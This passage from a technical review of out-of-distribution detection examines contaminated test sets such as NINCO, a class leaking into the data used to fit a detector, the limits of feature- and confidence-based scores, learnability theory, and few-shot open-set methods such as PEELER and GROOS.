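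The correlation that Vaze and colleagues found between closed-set accuracy and detection of unknown classes still holds after this work, but a good closed-set classifier is not enough, at least for a system that acts on confident predictions without review. On ImageNet, the softmax classifier in Chen and colleagues' tests had a respectable AUROC of 84.6%, yet at its default threshold it accepted 76.3% of the high-confidence unknowns. Some of those may be mislabelled images of known classes, a recurring fault in such test sets, but the bird and aircraft results show the same pattern. The correlation is also weaker for continual learners, which makes accuracy a less reliable guide. To know how often a system will be confidently wrong about unknown inputs, a developer has to measure that directly, at the threshold the system will use.

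## Out-of-distribution test sets that contained known classes

In several widely used test sets, a large share of the "unknown" images showed objects from the known classes. In another case, the network had learned the supposedly unknown class in training. Both faults make detectors look worse than they are, because accepting these images is counted as an error. Tuning a detector on the test's own unknowns makes it look better than it is.

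### Known objects in the test images

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, examined the image sets that researchers most often use as unknowns for ImageNet classifiers. They counted an image as unknown only if it showed no object from any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, even in the background. They inspected 400 random images from each set, enough to estimate the percentage containing known classes to within about five points, and excluded unclear cases.

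| Test set | Intended content | Images showing a known class |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 50 kinds of scene | 59.5% |
| Species | 1,316 species | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy | 1,000 other ImageNet classes | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | 1,000 other ImageNet classes | 41.6% |
| Textures | 47 patterns | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | images that fooled an earlier classifier | 20.2% |
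| OpenImage-O | images that human labellers judged unknown | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

Some of these images belong to a class that is known under another name. Places has a class "hayfield", and ImageNet has a class "hay". The Semantic Shift Benchmark treats the rainbow lorikeet as unknown, although "lorikeet" is an ImageNet class. Vaze and colleagues chose that benchmark's classes by their distance in ImageNet's tree, but the tree doesn't record every overlap. The tree's "police dog" class contains mostly images of German shepherds, a known class, yet has no direct link to any other dog class.

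Other images belong to a new class but also show a known object. Pictures labelled "striped" in Textures, for example, often show zebras. Whether these images count as errors depends on the definition used. Someone who cares only about the main subject could accept a flying fox photographed in front of oranges as a fair unknown, but would still count the hayfields as errors. The percentages in the table include both kinds of image.

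The flying fox image also shows how a better classifier can score worse. A vision transformer recognised the oranges confidently enough to accept the image as a known class, which counted as a mistake. The weaker ResNet-50 misclassified the animal as a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was so low that it rejected the image, which counted as correctly detecting an unknown.

This may have affected the results of Vaze and colleagues. On the easy set, a detector that separated the truly unknown images perfectly and scored pictures with known objects just like ordinary known images would have an AUROC of 0.534 × 0.5 + 0.466 × 1, or about 73%. Vaze and colleagues reported 78.7%, so their detector must have given many of the pictures with known objects lower scores than ordinary known images, perhaps because the objects were small or partly hidden. Those low scores were counted as correct and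 raised the AUROC. If stronger classifiers recognise more of these objects, the fault may also have weakened the correlation between accuracy and detection on ImageNet.

Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the effect by scoring the same vision transformer on their samples before and after removing the images with known objects. On Species, FPR95 fell by 25.6 points for the softmax score and by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. The Mahalanobis distance, the better detector, improved more on both datasets, so the faulty images had made its advantage look smaller than it was.

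### NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues then built a clean test set, NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects". They started with classes from existing collections, mostly Species, and added some from new web searches. They compared each class's definition with those of the ImageNet classes, consulting dictionaries, biological taxonomies and Wikipedia where necessary. They accepted the northern elephant seal because it lacks the external ears of a sea lion, a known class. The Sumatran orangutan was rejected because one of ImageNet's names for its orangutan class covers it.

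They next inspected every image themselves. Because 1,000 classes are too many to remember, the screen showed a vision transformer's top five predictions for each image. They removed any image that showed, or might have shown, an object from a known class, as well as images that didn't show the intended subject, such as photographs of animal tracks. This left 5,879 images in 64 classes. The predictions may have made them more likely to notice objects that the transformer recognised, which could slightly favour similar networks in the results.

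Detectors rank differently on NINCO than on the older sets. For one vision transformer, the best method changed from ViM to the Mahalanobis distance, and the relative Mahalanobis distance rose from sixth place to second. With the softmax score, transformers pretrained on captioned web images had led on the older sets, but a convolutional network, ConvNeXt, beat them on NINCO. These changes can't all be attributed to cleaning, because NINCO also contains different classes. The before-and-after comparison on Species and Places is better evidence that known objects distort results.

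Results on NINCO also complicate the case for the maximum logit and energy scores, which Wang and colleagues found the most dependable. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested 12 networks trained only on the usual 1,000 classes, and energy had a worse average FPR95 than the softmax score on 11 of them. For ConvNeXt, the average was 89.1% with energy and 64.7% with softmax. Energy did much better on several networks pretrained on the larger ImageNet, so its value depends heavily on the network.

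A test set of photographs misses some simple failures even when it contains no known classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues added 17 sets of artificial images, such as noise, stripes and plain colours, and counted a detector as failing a set if it accepted more than 10% of the images as in-distribution. ViM and the Mahalanobis distance each failed several sets on at least 21 of 26 networks. With ConvNeXt, both accepted every plain black image, which a broken camera could easily produce.

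Researchers have since made a larger hand-checked set, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images in 637 classes. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes it alongside NINCO.

### A trained class labelled as unknown

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a fault in the data used to fit a detector. The detector switches off parts of a trained network, summarises the network's reaction in 77 numbers, and scores them by their Mahalanobis distance from the average over the training data. On a collection of documents, its AUROC was 0.326, well below the 0.5 of guessing. The score inverted as follows:

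1. The network learned to classify several types of document, including memos.
2. The detector's average and spread came from training documents of all these types, so they included memos.
3. The test nevertheless treated memos as the unknown class. They resembled the other types, which seemed to make them a suitably hard case.
4. Memos lay closer to the average than most of the documents that served as known inputs, so the detector gave them higher scores.
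5. A random known document therefore outscored a random memo only about one time in three.

The leak alone explains why the detector couldn't recognise memos as new, but whether it does worse than guessing depends on where the leaked class lies in the data. If several equally large classes were each treated as the unknown in turn, with the same detector throughout, the AUROCs would average 0.5, because each pair of classes would be compared once in each direction. The AUROC is below 0.5 for a class near the centre of the data and above 0.5 for one near the edge.

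Balachandran corrected the test in two ways. Replacing the memos with advertisements, which the network had never seen, raised AUROC to 0.936 with the same network and fitted detector. Retraining the network without memos and leaving them out of the detector's data raised AUROC on memos from 0.326 to 0.911. AUROC for the Mahalanobis distance on the network's ordinary features rose from 0.555 to 0.937, so the more elaborate detector had no advantage on the corrected test.

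### The leak test

Retraining a network for every suspicious class takes a lot of compute, so Balachandran proposed a test that needs less. It trains a linear classifier on labelled examples to separate the supposed unknowns from the known inputs. It also runs two ordinary detectors fitted without any unknowns, one based on the Mahalanobis distance and the other on the distance to the nearest training examples. The test flags a leak if the classifier's AUROC is at least 0.95 and the better detector's is below 0.65.

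A network learns to separate the classes it trains on, so a labelled classifier should easily pick out a class that leaked into training, while a detector fitted on that class should score it as familiar. A new class that is just hard should be difficult for both. One text classifier had not seen posts from a newsgroup on Macintosh hardware in training. On those posts, the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60, but the labelled classifier reached only 0.882.

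Balachandran validated the test on four image classifiers, two trained on CIFAR-10 and two on CIFAR-100, using 20 deliberate leaks and 32 clean settings. The test detected 18 of the leaks and passed 31 of the clean settings. Twenty of the clean settings had the same network and supposed unknown class as a leak, but the detector's data excluded that class. The better detector's AUROC was between 0.25 and 0.78 with the leak and between 0.81 and 1.00 without it. This matched comparison is the strongest evidence that the detector's data caused the low scores, though the 52 settings share only four networks and are far from independent.

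Both missed leaks involved the CIFAR-10 class "cat", which lies near the edge of the data, so detectors scored 0.76 and 0.78 on it despite the leak. The false alarm came from a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested with CIFAR-10 as the unknown data. CIFAR-10's broad classes overlap in content with CIFAR-100's narrower ones, so the two datasets are hard to tell apart even without a leak.

Balachandran recommends running the test on a network's ordinary features, because it produced several false alarms when run on the 77 numbers. But on ordinary features, the test caught the original memo leak in only two of five runs. A pass is therefore weak evidence when the detectors score just above 0.65, and refitting them without the suspect class is the better check.

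Balachandran also applied the test to 24 standard pairs, each made up of one of the four networks and a set of unknown images. The test flagged only one pair, the same CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as the unknown set, and found no leak into the detectors' data. The memo case shows that this mistake can happen, but not that it is common.

The audit didn't check for the class overlap that Bitterwolf and colleagues studied, and a test set can pass its leak test despite that overlap. Two of the 24 pairs use STL-10 as the unknown dataset for a CIFAR-10 network. The two datasets share nine of their ten classes, so most of the "unknown" images show known classes. Both pairs still passed because the better detector scored 0.77 on one and 0.80 on the other, presumably by picking up differences between the two collections of photographs.

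Ascarate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) describe a related failure in *Testing the Test*. When they split the classes of one dataset into normal and anomalous, AUROC sometimes collapsed or inverted because the two groups overlapped in the data the detector used. Their warning sign is the mix of normal and anomalous examples among each input's nearest neighbours. Balachandran tried this check on the 52 settings and found it no better than guessing at identifying leaks, with an AUROC of 0.52. The check measures overlap between groups, but a leaked class usually forms its own cluster, so its examples' nearest neighbours belong to the same class.

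### Unknowns used for tuning

Even truly unknown images can give misleading results if researchers use them to tune the detector. Many detectors have settings, such as the temperature in the energy score. Someone who tries 20 temperatures and reports the best result on the test unknowns has used information that a real user wouldn't have. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found this practice in several influential papers. It also acknowledges that the benchmark's first version let the classes of training outliers overlap with those of the test unknowns, which turned detection into ordinary classification.

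The new version keeps separate unknowns for training, tuning and testing, with no classes in common. The known images for tuning are separate too. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a detector may train on unknowns from 597 ImageNet classes and tune on 1,000 images from 20 TinyImageNet classes. It is then tested on the rest of TinyImageNet, the other CIFAR dataset, and four sets of digits, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, the detector tunes on 1,763 images from OpenImage-O and has no unknowns to train on, because Zhang and colleagues found it hard to avoid overlap with the test set.

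This prevents direct reuse, but the tuning images still come from the same collections as some of the test images. Wang and colleagues found that such resemblance can matter a great deal for Outlier Exposure, even though the training and test classes were different. On the CIFAR-100 part of OpenOOD v1.5, the method achieved an AUROC of 88.3% on near-OOD images, compared with 80.3% for the softmax score. These images included TinyImageNet pictures similar to the training outliers. On far-OOD images, the gain was less than four points.

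OpenOOD v1.5 also retains some of the older contamination. Its ImageNet test includes NINCO, but the near-OOD average gives equal weight to the hard set from the Semantic Shift Benchmark, and the far-OOD sets include Textures.

Its full-spectrum test adds covariate shift to the known classes by including corrupted photographs, drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. The detector should accept all of these. There is disagreement over whether a detector should reject a drawing of a dog, and this benchmark counts rejection as an error. AUROC on near-OOD images fell by more than ten points for most methods, and from 76.0% to 60.8% for the softmax score.

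Part of that drop is arguably reasonable caution. The classifier's accuracy also fell, from 76.2% to 54.4%, so the network would have mislabelled some of the known-class images that detectors rejected. The full-spectrum AUROC still counts those rejections as errors, because it measures whether a detector can tell a new class from a new style, not whether the classifier's answer can be trusted.

### Building a clean split

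These faults suggest a procedure for building a test of novelty:

1. Decide whether a known object in the background makes an image known, and whether drawings or damaged photographs of known classes should pass.
2. Compare the definitions of the candidate classes with those of the known classes, including synonyms, subtypes and broader categories. Comparing names is not enough.
3. Inspect the images by hand, without showing the inspectors any detector's output. If there are too many, inspect a random sample from each source and report how many contain known objects.
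4. Remove the unknown classes from the network's training data and from any data used to fit the detector. With web-scale pretraining, it may be impossible to establish that the network has never seen them.
5. Put different classes in the training, tuning and test groups, and take at least some test classes from a source that the other groups don't use.
6. Run the leak test. If any AUROC is near or below 0.5, refit the detector without the suspect class before blaming the method.
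7. Fix all settings before scoring the test unknowns, and report results for each class as well as the average.

For a continual learner, steps 4 and 5 apply again after every task. On Split CIFAR-100, the classes of task 4 can serve as unknowns after task 3, but only if the detector's averages and covariance matrix come from the first three tasks alone. Once the network has trained on task 4, those classes count as known.

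## What a classifier's features and confidence can reveal about novelty

Correcting a faulty test doesn't help if the classifier behind the detector never learned what separates the new classes from the old ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that this is a basic flaw in post-hoc detection. Some scores, such as the Mahalanobis distance, measure how unusual an image's features are, while others, such as the maximum softmax probability, measure the network's confidence in its choice among the known classes. Neither kind measures whether the image comes from a different distribution, and an image from a new class can have ordinary features and a confident label. The paper's experiments show that these failures happen, but they don't show that the failures are as unavoidable as the paper claims.

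### Dogs and a network that learned cats

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, to classify CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of test images correctly. They then tested it on dogs, a class it had not been trained on. A network can tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks by fur or legs, which dogs also have, and nothing in its training rewards it for learning how cats and dogs differ. The dogs' features fell almost entirely among the cats'. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was 0.537, barely better than guessing.

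Confidence scores can't avoid this problem, because the network computes its logits from the same features. In another experiment, a smaller network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with high confidence, nearly indistinguishable from its confidence on real trucks.

Networks trained on two or three classes are extreme cases. A network trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes has to make many more distinctions, some of which may also help with new classes.

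### Indistinguishable and irrelevant features

Li and colleagues measured how much error remains on ImageNet by testing two ResNets and two vision transformers on three sets of unknowns, including the hand-checked ImageNet-OOD. For each pairing of model and set, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on labelled features of known and unknown images, then tested it on held-out images. A real detector has no labelled unknowns to learn from, so they treat the oracle's AUROC as the ceiling for any feature-based method. They attribute the oracle's remaining error to known and unknown images having indistinguishable features.

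Another part of the error comes from irrelevant features. The Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in every direction of the feature space, although only a few directions may separate a given set of unknown images from the known ones. Li and colleagues ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, on the features of known and unknown images together. They kept whichever number of directions (32, 64, 128 or 256) gave the best result. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average.

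Suppose the ordinary Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 80%, the version with selected directions 91%, and the oracle 94%. Of the 20 points of total error, 6 come from indistinguishable features, 11 from irrelevant ones and 3 from other causes. For the vision transformers, the error from other causes was close to zero, so selecting the right directions worked almost as well as the oracle.

However, the directions that help detection depend on the unknown images. For one transformer, the directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection much worse on Textures and on iNaturalist's plants. ViM and the relative Mahalanobis distance, which are meant to discount irrelevant directions using only known images, gave the transformers little or no improvement.

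Li and colleagues go too far in calling the oracle's error irreducible. The oracle is a linear classifier, so it can miss a curved boundary between known and unknown images. It also uses features from only one late layer, and earlier layers may retain details that this layer discards. Still, a faulty test like the one Balachandran corrected can't explain the need to select directions, because that need also appears on ImageNet-OOD.

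### Ambiguous images and confident mistakes

Low confidence doesn't always indicate a new class. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, so a good classifier should divide its probability among them. When Li and colleagues used only these photographs as the known images and ImageNet-OOD as the unknowns, confidence scores separated the two with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

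*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) measured the same confusion on a larger scale, testing 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet by different methods. The table gives average AUROCs for three detectors. KNN measures the distance to nearby training images, and GRAM uses statistics of the features in layers throughout the network.

| Score | Correctly classified known images vs unknowns | Misclassified known images vs unknowns | Correctly classified vs misclassified known images |
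|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 90.7% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| KNN | 89.1% | 84.0% | 63.2% |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% | 50.0% |

Softmax probability is useful for detecting the network's mistakes, so misclassified known images tend to be confused with unknown ones. GRAM scores don't distinguish correct classifications from incorrect ones at all, but they separate both from unknowns equally well. The confusion that Li and colleagues describe therefore affects some scores much more than others. These averages include easy unknowns such as handwritten digits, so they don't show that GRAM would work on a problem like the cats and dogs.

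The opposite error is to label an unknown input confidently. Two of Li and colleagues' examples are weaker evidence of this error than they seem. Confidence scores did no better than chance on the "striped" pictures in Textures, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found that many of those pictures show zebras, a known class. The other example is a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its FPR95 was at least 95% on sentence pairs from another dataset, SNLI. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data and differs mainly in its source, image captions. This is covariate shift, so a user may well want the model to accept those pairs.

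The results on ImageNet-OOD are harder to dismiss. The largest model, DINOv2 ViT-G/14, had an FPR95 of 56% with the softmax score and 45% with the maximum logit.

### Attempts to fix the problem

On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found that Outlier Exposure, which trains a network to give low-confidence predictions on unfamiliar images, improved detection of most new classes but not of handwritten digits. It also lowered accuracy by over 10% on corrupted or newly collected images of the known classes.

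Adding an "unseen" class has a weakness similar to that of the background class Palechor and colleagues tested. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Separately trained networks often disagree about unfamiliar inputs, so an ensemble can use their disagreement to estimate epistemic uncertainty, the doubt that comes from having limited data. Li and colleagues object that this doubt shrinks as the training set grows, while new classes remain just as possible. They demonstrated this with a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, approximating the range of final layers that would fit the data. With more training data, the range narrowed and detection got worse, approaching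 a single network's performance.

That experiment varied only one linear layer, whose weights are easy to estimate precisely with enough data. Separately trained deep networks can disagree on a new image even when they agree on every known one. The experiment therefore shows that epistemic uncertainty differs from novelty, but it doesn't show that ensembles of deep networks become less useful as data accumulates.

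Performance improves slowly as models get larger. Li and colleagues tested 12 models of different sizes and pretraining methods. Even with DINOv2 ViT-G/14, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was over 5%, and the best of six ordinary detectors did worse. They recommend pretraining on many classes because it generally improves detection.

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested newer models on mislabelled photographs from ImageNet's own validation set that show no known class. They found 655 that they could identify with confidence, including one of a Denison barb, a fish, that ImageNet labels as an electric ray. DINOv3, with 6.7 billion parameters, had an FPR95 of 64.4% on these images, even with the best of 21 detectors. The images are especially difficult because people had once accepted them as members of known classes.

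Their most informative experiment used models that match images to written class names. A detector built on such a model can compare an image with the names of possible unknown classes as well as known ones, and reject the image if it matches the unknown names too well. With only the known names, SigLIP2-g accepted 71.8% of the unknown images as known. Adding similar classes that a language model suggested for each known class reduced this to 51.3%, while adding the true names of the unknown classes reduced it to 6.0%. The model's features contained most of the necessary information, but using it required knowing which distinctions mattered, much as with the Mahalanobis distance.

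### Generative models

A generative model estimates the probability density of an input under the training distribution, written p(x), which seems closer to what a detector needs. Li and colleagues point out that p(x) is only half of the comparison. Whether an input is likely to be unknown depends on the ratio

p(x | unknown) / p(x)

and p(x) doesn't determine the numerator. In their example, known inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, unknown inputs come from one centred on 2, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The model is a third curve of the same width, whose centre can move.

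The accurate model is centred on 0 and gives high scores to numbers near 0. Its AUROC is 0.855. Moving the centre far to the left makes the model useless as a description of known inputs, but it now always gives lower numbers higher scores. AUROC rises to 0.921, the best possible for these two curves.

The inaccurate model does better only because the unknowns happen to lie on the right. If they were centred on −2, its AUROC would be 0.079, while the accurate model's would still be 0.855. No density model is best for every kind of unknown, but an accurate one remains a sensible choice for someone who doesn't know where the unknowns lie.

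Experiments on images also show that describing known data better doesn't guarantee better detection of novel inputs. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis distance with one that treats all directions alike. The result fitted the known features less well but detected ImageNet-OOD better at every step. The Diffusion Transformer, an image generator, detected iNaturalist plants reasonably well but failed badly on Textures.

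### When detection is learnable

In 2022, Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when any algorithm could learn detection from known examples alone. They consider a set of possible domains, each of which pairs a known distribution with an unknown one, and a set H of classifiers that the algorithm can choose from. If a share α of the test inputs is unknown, the risk of a classifier h is

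R(h) = (1 − α) × R_in(h) + α × R_out(h)

where R_in is its average loss on known inputs and R_out its average loss on unknown ones. Detection is learnable if, as the number of training examples grows, some algorithm's expected risk approaches the lowest risk available in H, at a rate guaranteed for every domain in the set.

One of their theorems rules this out under the following conditions:

- α is not given, and could be anything from 0 up to but not including 1;
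- in at least one domain, the known and unknown distributions overlap;
- for that domain, H contains classifiers with R_in as close to 0 as desired, and classifiers with R_out as close to 0 as desired.

Suppose half of the known inputs and half of the unknown ones fall in a region where they look exactly alike, and each mistake has a loss of 1. If a fraction α of all inputs is unknown, a detector that accepts everything in this region has a risk of 0.5α, and one that rejects everything in it has a risk of 0.5(1 − α). Accepting is therefore better only if fewer than half of all inputs are unknown. The training data looks the same whether or not that is true, so no algorithm can learn which to do.

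The problem isn't only that α is unknown, which doesn't affect AUROC. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) also proves impossibility theorems in a version of the theory that fits the usual evaluation measures. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that detection can remain unlearnable without any overlap, even if the rate of learning is allowed to differ between domains. Any finite sample of known inputs fits infinitely many domains, which can differ in what lies between the examples.

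Fang and colleagues also give a condition for success when all inputs lie in a bounded region and there are finitely many possible known distributions. Detection is then learnable if and only if, for each known distribution and every ε > 0, H contains a single classifier whose R_in and R_out are each within ε of the lowest in H for every unknown distribution that could accompany the known one.

This condition is easier to meet when fewer unknown distributions are possible. For the aeroplane, cat and truck network, one classifier would have to accept cats and reject dogs if dogs could appear, but not if the only unknown inputs were ships. The theory assumes that the algorithm's designer knows the set of possible domains, which in practice means knowing roughly which kinds of input could appear.

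Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection is learnable if a fixed minimum distance separates known from unknown inputs, although the number of examples needed may vary without limit between domains. They suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties of this kind. A detector that works on features also needs those features to preserve the separation, which they did not do for the cats and dogs.

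### Benchmarks, bounded deployments and rankings

Detectors work well on many benchmarks. In the tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues, the EVA02-L network accepted 1.2% of iNaturalist's plants and 16.9% of NINCO, compared with 65.0% of the mislabelled ImageNet photographs. They chose the best detector for each set after seeing the results, so these figures are somewhat optimistic. Even so, if a system's unknowns resemble the plants, its owner has little reason to worry about the mislabelled photographs.

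Many systems operate in similarly limited surroundings. A camera on a bottling line might encounter broken glass or the wrong caps, but hardly ever an object unrelated to bottling. Developers can collect examples of the likely unknowns and train an additional class on them. Li and colleagues accept this solution when the examples are representative, but consider it unrealistic for systems such as self-driving cars, which keep encountering new kinds of objects.

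Choosing a detector by its published ranking is risky even when you know what kinds of unknown inputs to expect. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 detection scores on classifiers for four datasets of small images. The classifiers were either convolutional networks trained from scratch by one of three methods or pretrained vision transformers.

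On the convolutional networks, energy and the maximum logit most consistently performed best at detecting near unknowns. Scores based on the geometry of the features, such as the distance to a decision boundary, did relatively better as the unknowns became more distant. On the transformers, no family of scores was best for near unknowns. For more distant ones, the best scores mostly measured how much of an image's features lay outside the main patterns of the training data. Pretraining may explain part of this difference, since only the transformers were pretrained.

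Rankings also changed between small images and ImageNet. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured each score's regret, its shortfall from the best score for the same network and unknowns. Regret is in thousandths of AUGRC, a measure of errors averaged over all thresholds. CTM, the strongest single choice on small images, had an average regret of 7.8 across 47 ImageNet models, compared with 4.6 for the best single score in hindsight. The gap was much wider for near unknowns, at 14.9 compared with 2.8.

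They also tried to predict which scores would suit a network by measuring how tightly its training features cluster. When they moved from one type of convolutional network to another, the predicted shortlists had 55% to 80% less regret than the best single score. On ImageNet, the shortlists contained about eight scores and had an average regret of 1.05, compared with 1.25 for random shortlists of the same size. Both figures count only the best score on each list, which a user without examples of unknowns couldn't identify.

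Detector rankings can change even when the network design is fixed. Across the 56 versions of ResNet-50 that Krumpl and colleagues tested, the pairing of training method and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either factor explained alone. Average detection also improved with accuracy only up to the accuracy the original training method reached, which limits the correlation that Vaze and colleagues reported. A developer therefore has to compare detectors on the network they intend to use, with unknowns like those they expect. In continual learning, the network's features can change with every task, so the best detector may change too.

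## Few-shot episodes with queries from outside the support set

A few-shot learner gets a new set of known classes in every episode, and in the standard miniImageNet episode every query belongs to one of those classes. In *Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition using Meta-Learning*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2020) added queries from five other classes, and the network should reject these queries. (A different group proposed the energy score.) Their method, PEELER, became the usual baseline for later work.

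### The PEELER episode

Liu and colleagues used a version of miniImageNet with 64 classes for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing. A test episode has four steps:

1. Draw ten of the 20 test classes at random and make five of them known and five unknown.
2. Give the network one or five labelled images of each known class as the support set.
3. Present queries from all ten classes, and measure accuracy on the known queries and AUROC on all of them.
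4. Repeat this 600 times with new draws and average the results.

PEELER builds on the prototypical network, which averages the features of each class's support images to get a prototype of the class. If d(k) is the distance from a query to the prototype of class k, the probability of that class is

p(k) = exp(−d(k)) / [exp(−d(1)) + … + exp(−d(5))]

PEELER's training teaches the network to spread these probabilities out when a query is unknown. Each training episode also has five known and five unknown classes, all drawn from the 64 training classes. The loss is

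loss = sum over known queries of −log p(correct class) + λ × sum over unknown queries of [p(1) log p(1) + … + p(5) log p(5)]

The first part is the usual cross-entropy. The bracket in the second part is the negative of the entropy, and λ sets its weight. If the network gives an unknown query a probability of 96% for one class and 1% for each of the other four, the bracket equals −0.22. If it gives every class 20%, the bracket equals −1.61, the lowest possible value. Minimising the loss therefore trains the network to give unknown queries nearly equal probabilities across the classes. At test time, PEELER rejects queries whose highest probability is low.

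PEELER also replaces the Euclidean distance with a Mahalanobis distance that uses a separate spread for each class and feature. Spread can't be measured from a single support image, so a second network predicts it from that image.

| Method | Accuracy, 1 shot | AUROC, 1 shot | Accuracy, 5 shots | AUROC, 5 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network | 56.3% | 58.9% | 74.2% | 66.0% |
| With entropy term only | 56.3% | 60.9% | 74.1% | 67.9% |
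| With predicted spreads only | 57.9% | 58.7% | 75.3% | 66.5% |
| PEELER (both) | 58.3% | 61.7% | 75.1% | 69.9% |
| OpenMax | 57.9% | 58.9% | 75.3% | 67.5% |
| Counterfactual images | 57.9% | 52.2% | 75.3% | 53.3% |

The last two rows show open-set methods designed for large training sets. OpenMax recalibrates the class scores using extreme value statistics, and the counterfactual method trains on generated images that resemble known classes but belong to none of them. Liu and colleagues adapted both to few-shot episodes and gave them the predicted spreads.

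PEELER had the highest AUROC, but with one support image per class, a random unknown query scored higher than a random known one about 38% of the time. Going from one to five support images per class raised the plain network's AUROC by seven points, more than all of PEELER's changes together.

The published figures have also been hard to reproduce. *Reconstruction guided Meta-learning for Few Shot Open Set Recognition* (Nag, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2021) reports that PEELER's official code gave AUROCs of 59.4% at one shot and 64.2% at five, with accuracy about ten points below the published values. With a different network, pretrained as an ordinary classifier, AUROC rose to 64.9% and 73.6%. Changing the network and pretraining thus made a bigger difference than the gap between PEELER and its baselines.

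PEELER's one-shot AUROC rose to 75.0% with ten known classes instead of five, although its accuracy fell to 41.9%. Liu and colleagues credit the greater diversity of classes. The rise is still puzzling. An unknown query also has more prototypes it might resemble, so one would expect detection to get harder.

### The same image as known and unknown

Kvinge, Howland and colleagues (2021), in *One Representation to Rule Them All*, call a query out-of-support if it comes from the same data distribution as the labelled examples in the support set but belongs to a class missing from that set. In their example, all the images show dogs. If the support set contains Newfoundlands and pugs, a Labrador is out-of-support. In the next episode, the support set might contain Labradors but not pugs, so a pug would be out-of-support.

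Ordinary OOD detectors don't face such reversals. Suppose a detector ignored the support set and gave one image of a Newfoundland a higher in-distribution score than one of a Labrador. It would rank the pair correctly when Newfoundlands were known and Labradors unknown, and incorrectly when the roles were reversed. Random draws make both cases equally likely, so its average AUROC would be exactly 0.5. To do better, a detector must compare the query with the support set.

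Kvinge and colleagues' method, GROOS, adds one fixed point to the feature space to represent the data in general. It rejects a query that is close to this generic point compared with its distances to the class prototypes. For this to work in every episode, the features of each image have to satisfy

distance to own class < distance to generic point < distance to any other class

The first inequality lets the network accept the image when its class is in the support set. The second makes the generic point the closest remaining option when the image's class is absent.

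Kvinge and colleagues tested five-way episodes with five support images per class, 40 known queries and 40 unknown ones. The next table compares GROOS with a simpler score, the distance to the nearest prototype, and with Centered GROOS, which moves the generic point to the average of all the support images and queries.

| Training data | Test data | Nearest prototype | GROOS | Centered GROOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
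| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | 88.6% | 90.2% | 88.4% |
| Birds | Birds | 89.2% | 90.6% | 89.5% |
| Handwritten characters | Handwritten characters | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 95.0% | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| ImageNet | Fruits | 95.3% | 91.2% | 96.2% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 80.1% | 74.3% | 80.6% |
| ImageNet | Handwritten characters | 85.5% | 74.6% | 82.1% |
| ImageNet | Textures | 72.7% | 75.2% | 82.3% |
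| ImageNet | Aircraft | 59.4% | 53.8% | 61.8% |

*AUROC. Training and test classes never overlap.*

These figures are far above PEELER's, partly because the networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, including the classes held back for the ImageNet test. With a small four-layer network, the nearest-prototype score was only 67.2% on CIFAR-100.

GROOS did best when training and test images came from the same dataset. On new datasets it usually did worse than the nearest-prototype score, presumably because the network had learned to arrange only familiar kinds of images around the generic point. All the methods did badly on aircraft, much like the network that had learned cats but couldn't recognise dogs as new. Training on general photographs rarely requires a network to tell aircraft models apart.

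Centered GROOS performed better on new datasets, but it needs a whole batch of queries before it can evaluate any of them. Its generic point also depends on how many queries in the batch are unknown.

### Few examples of fixed classes

Some tests described as "few-shot" and "out-of-distribution" address a different problem. *Towards Few-shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2023) keeps the known classes fixed and gives the learner 2, 4, 8 or 16 training images of each. The known classes come from ImageNet, CIFAR-100, a set of 101 foods or a set of pet breeds, and the unknown images come from other datasets. Even with two images per class, a learner given the ImageNet classes has 2,000 labelled images, compared with five in a one-shot episode. Because the known classes never change, a detector can also succeed without comparing queries with a support set.

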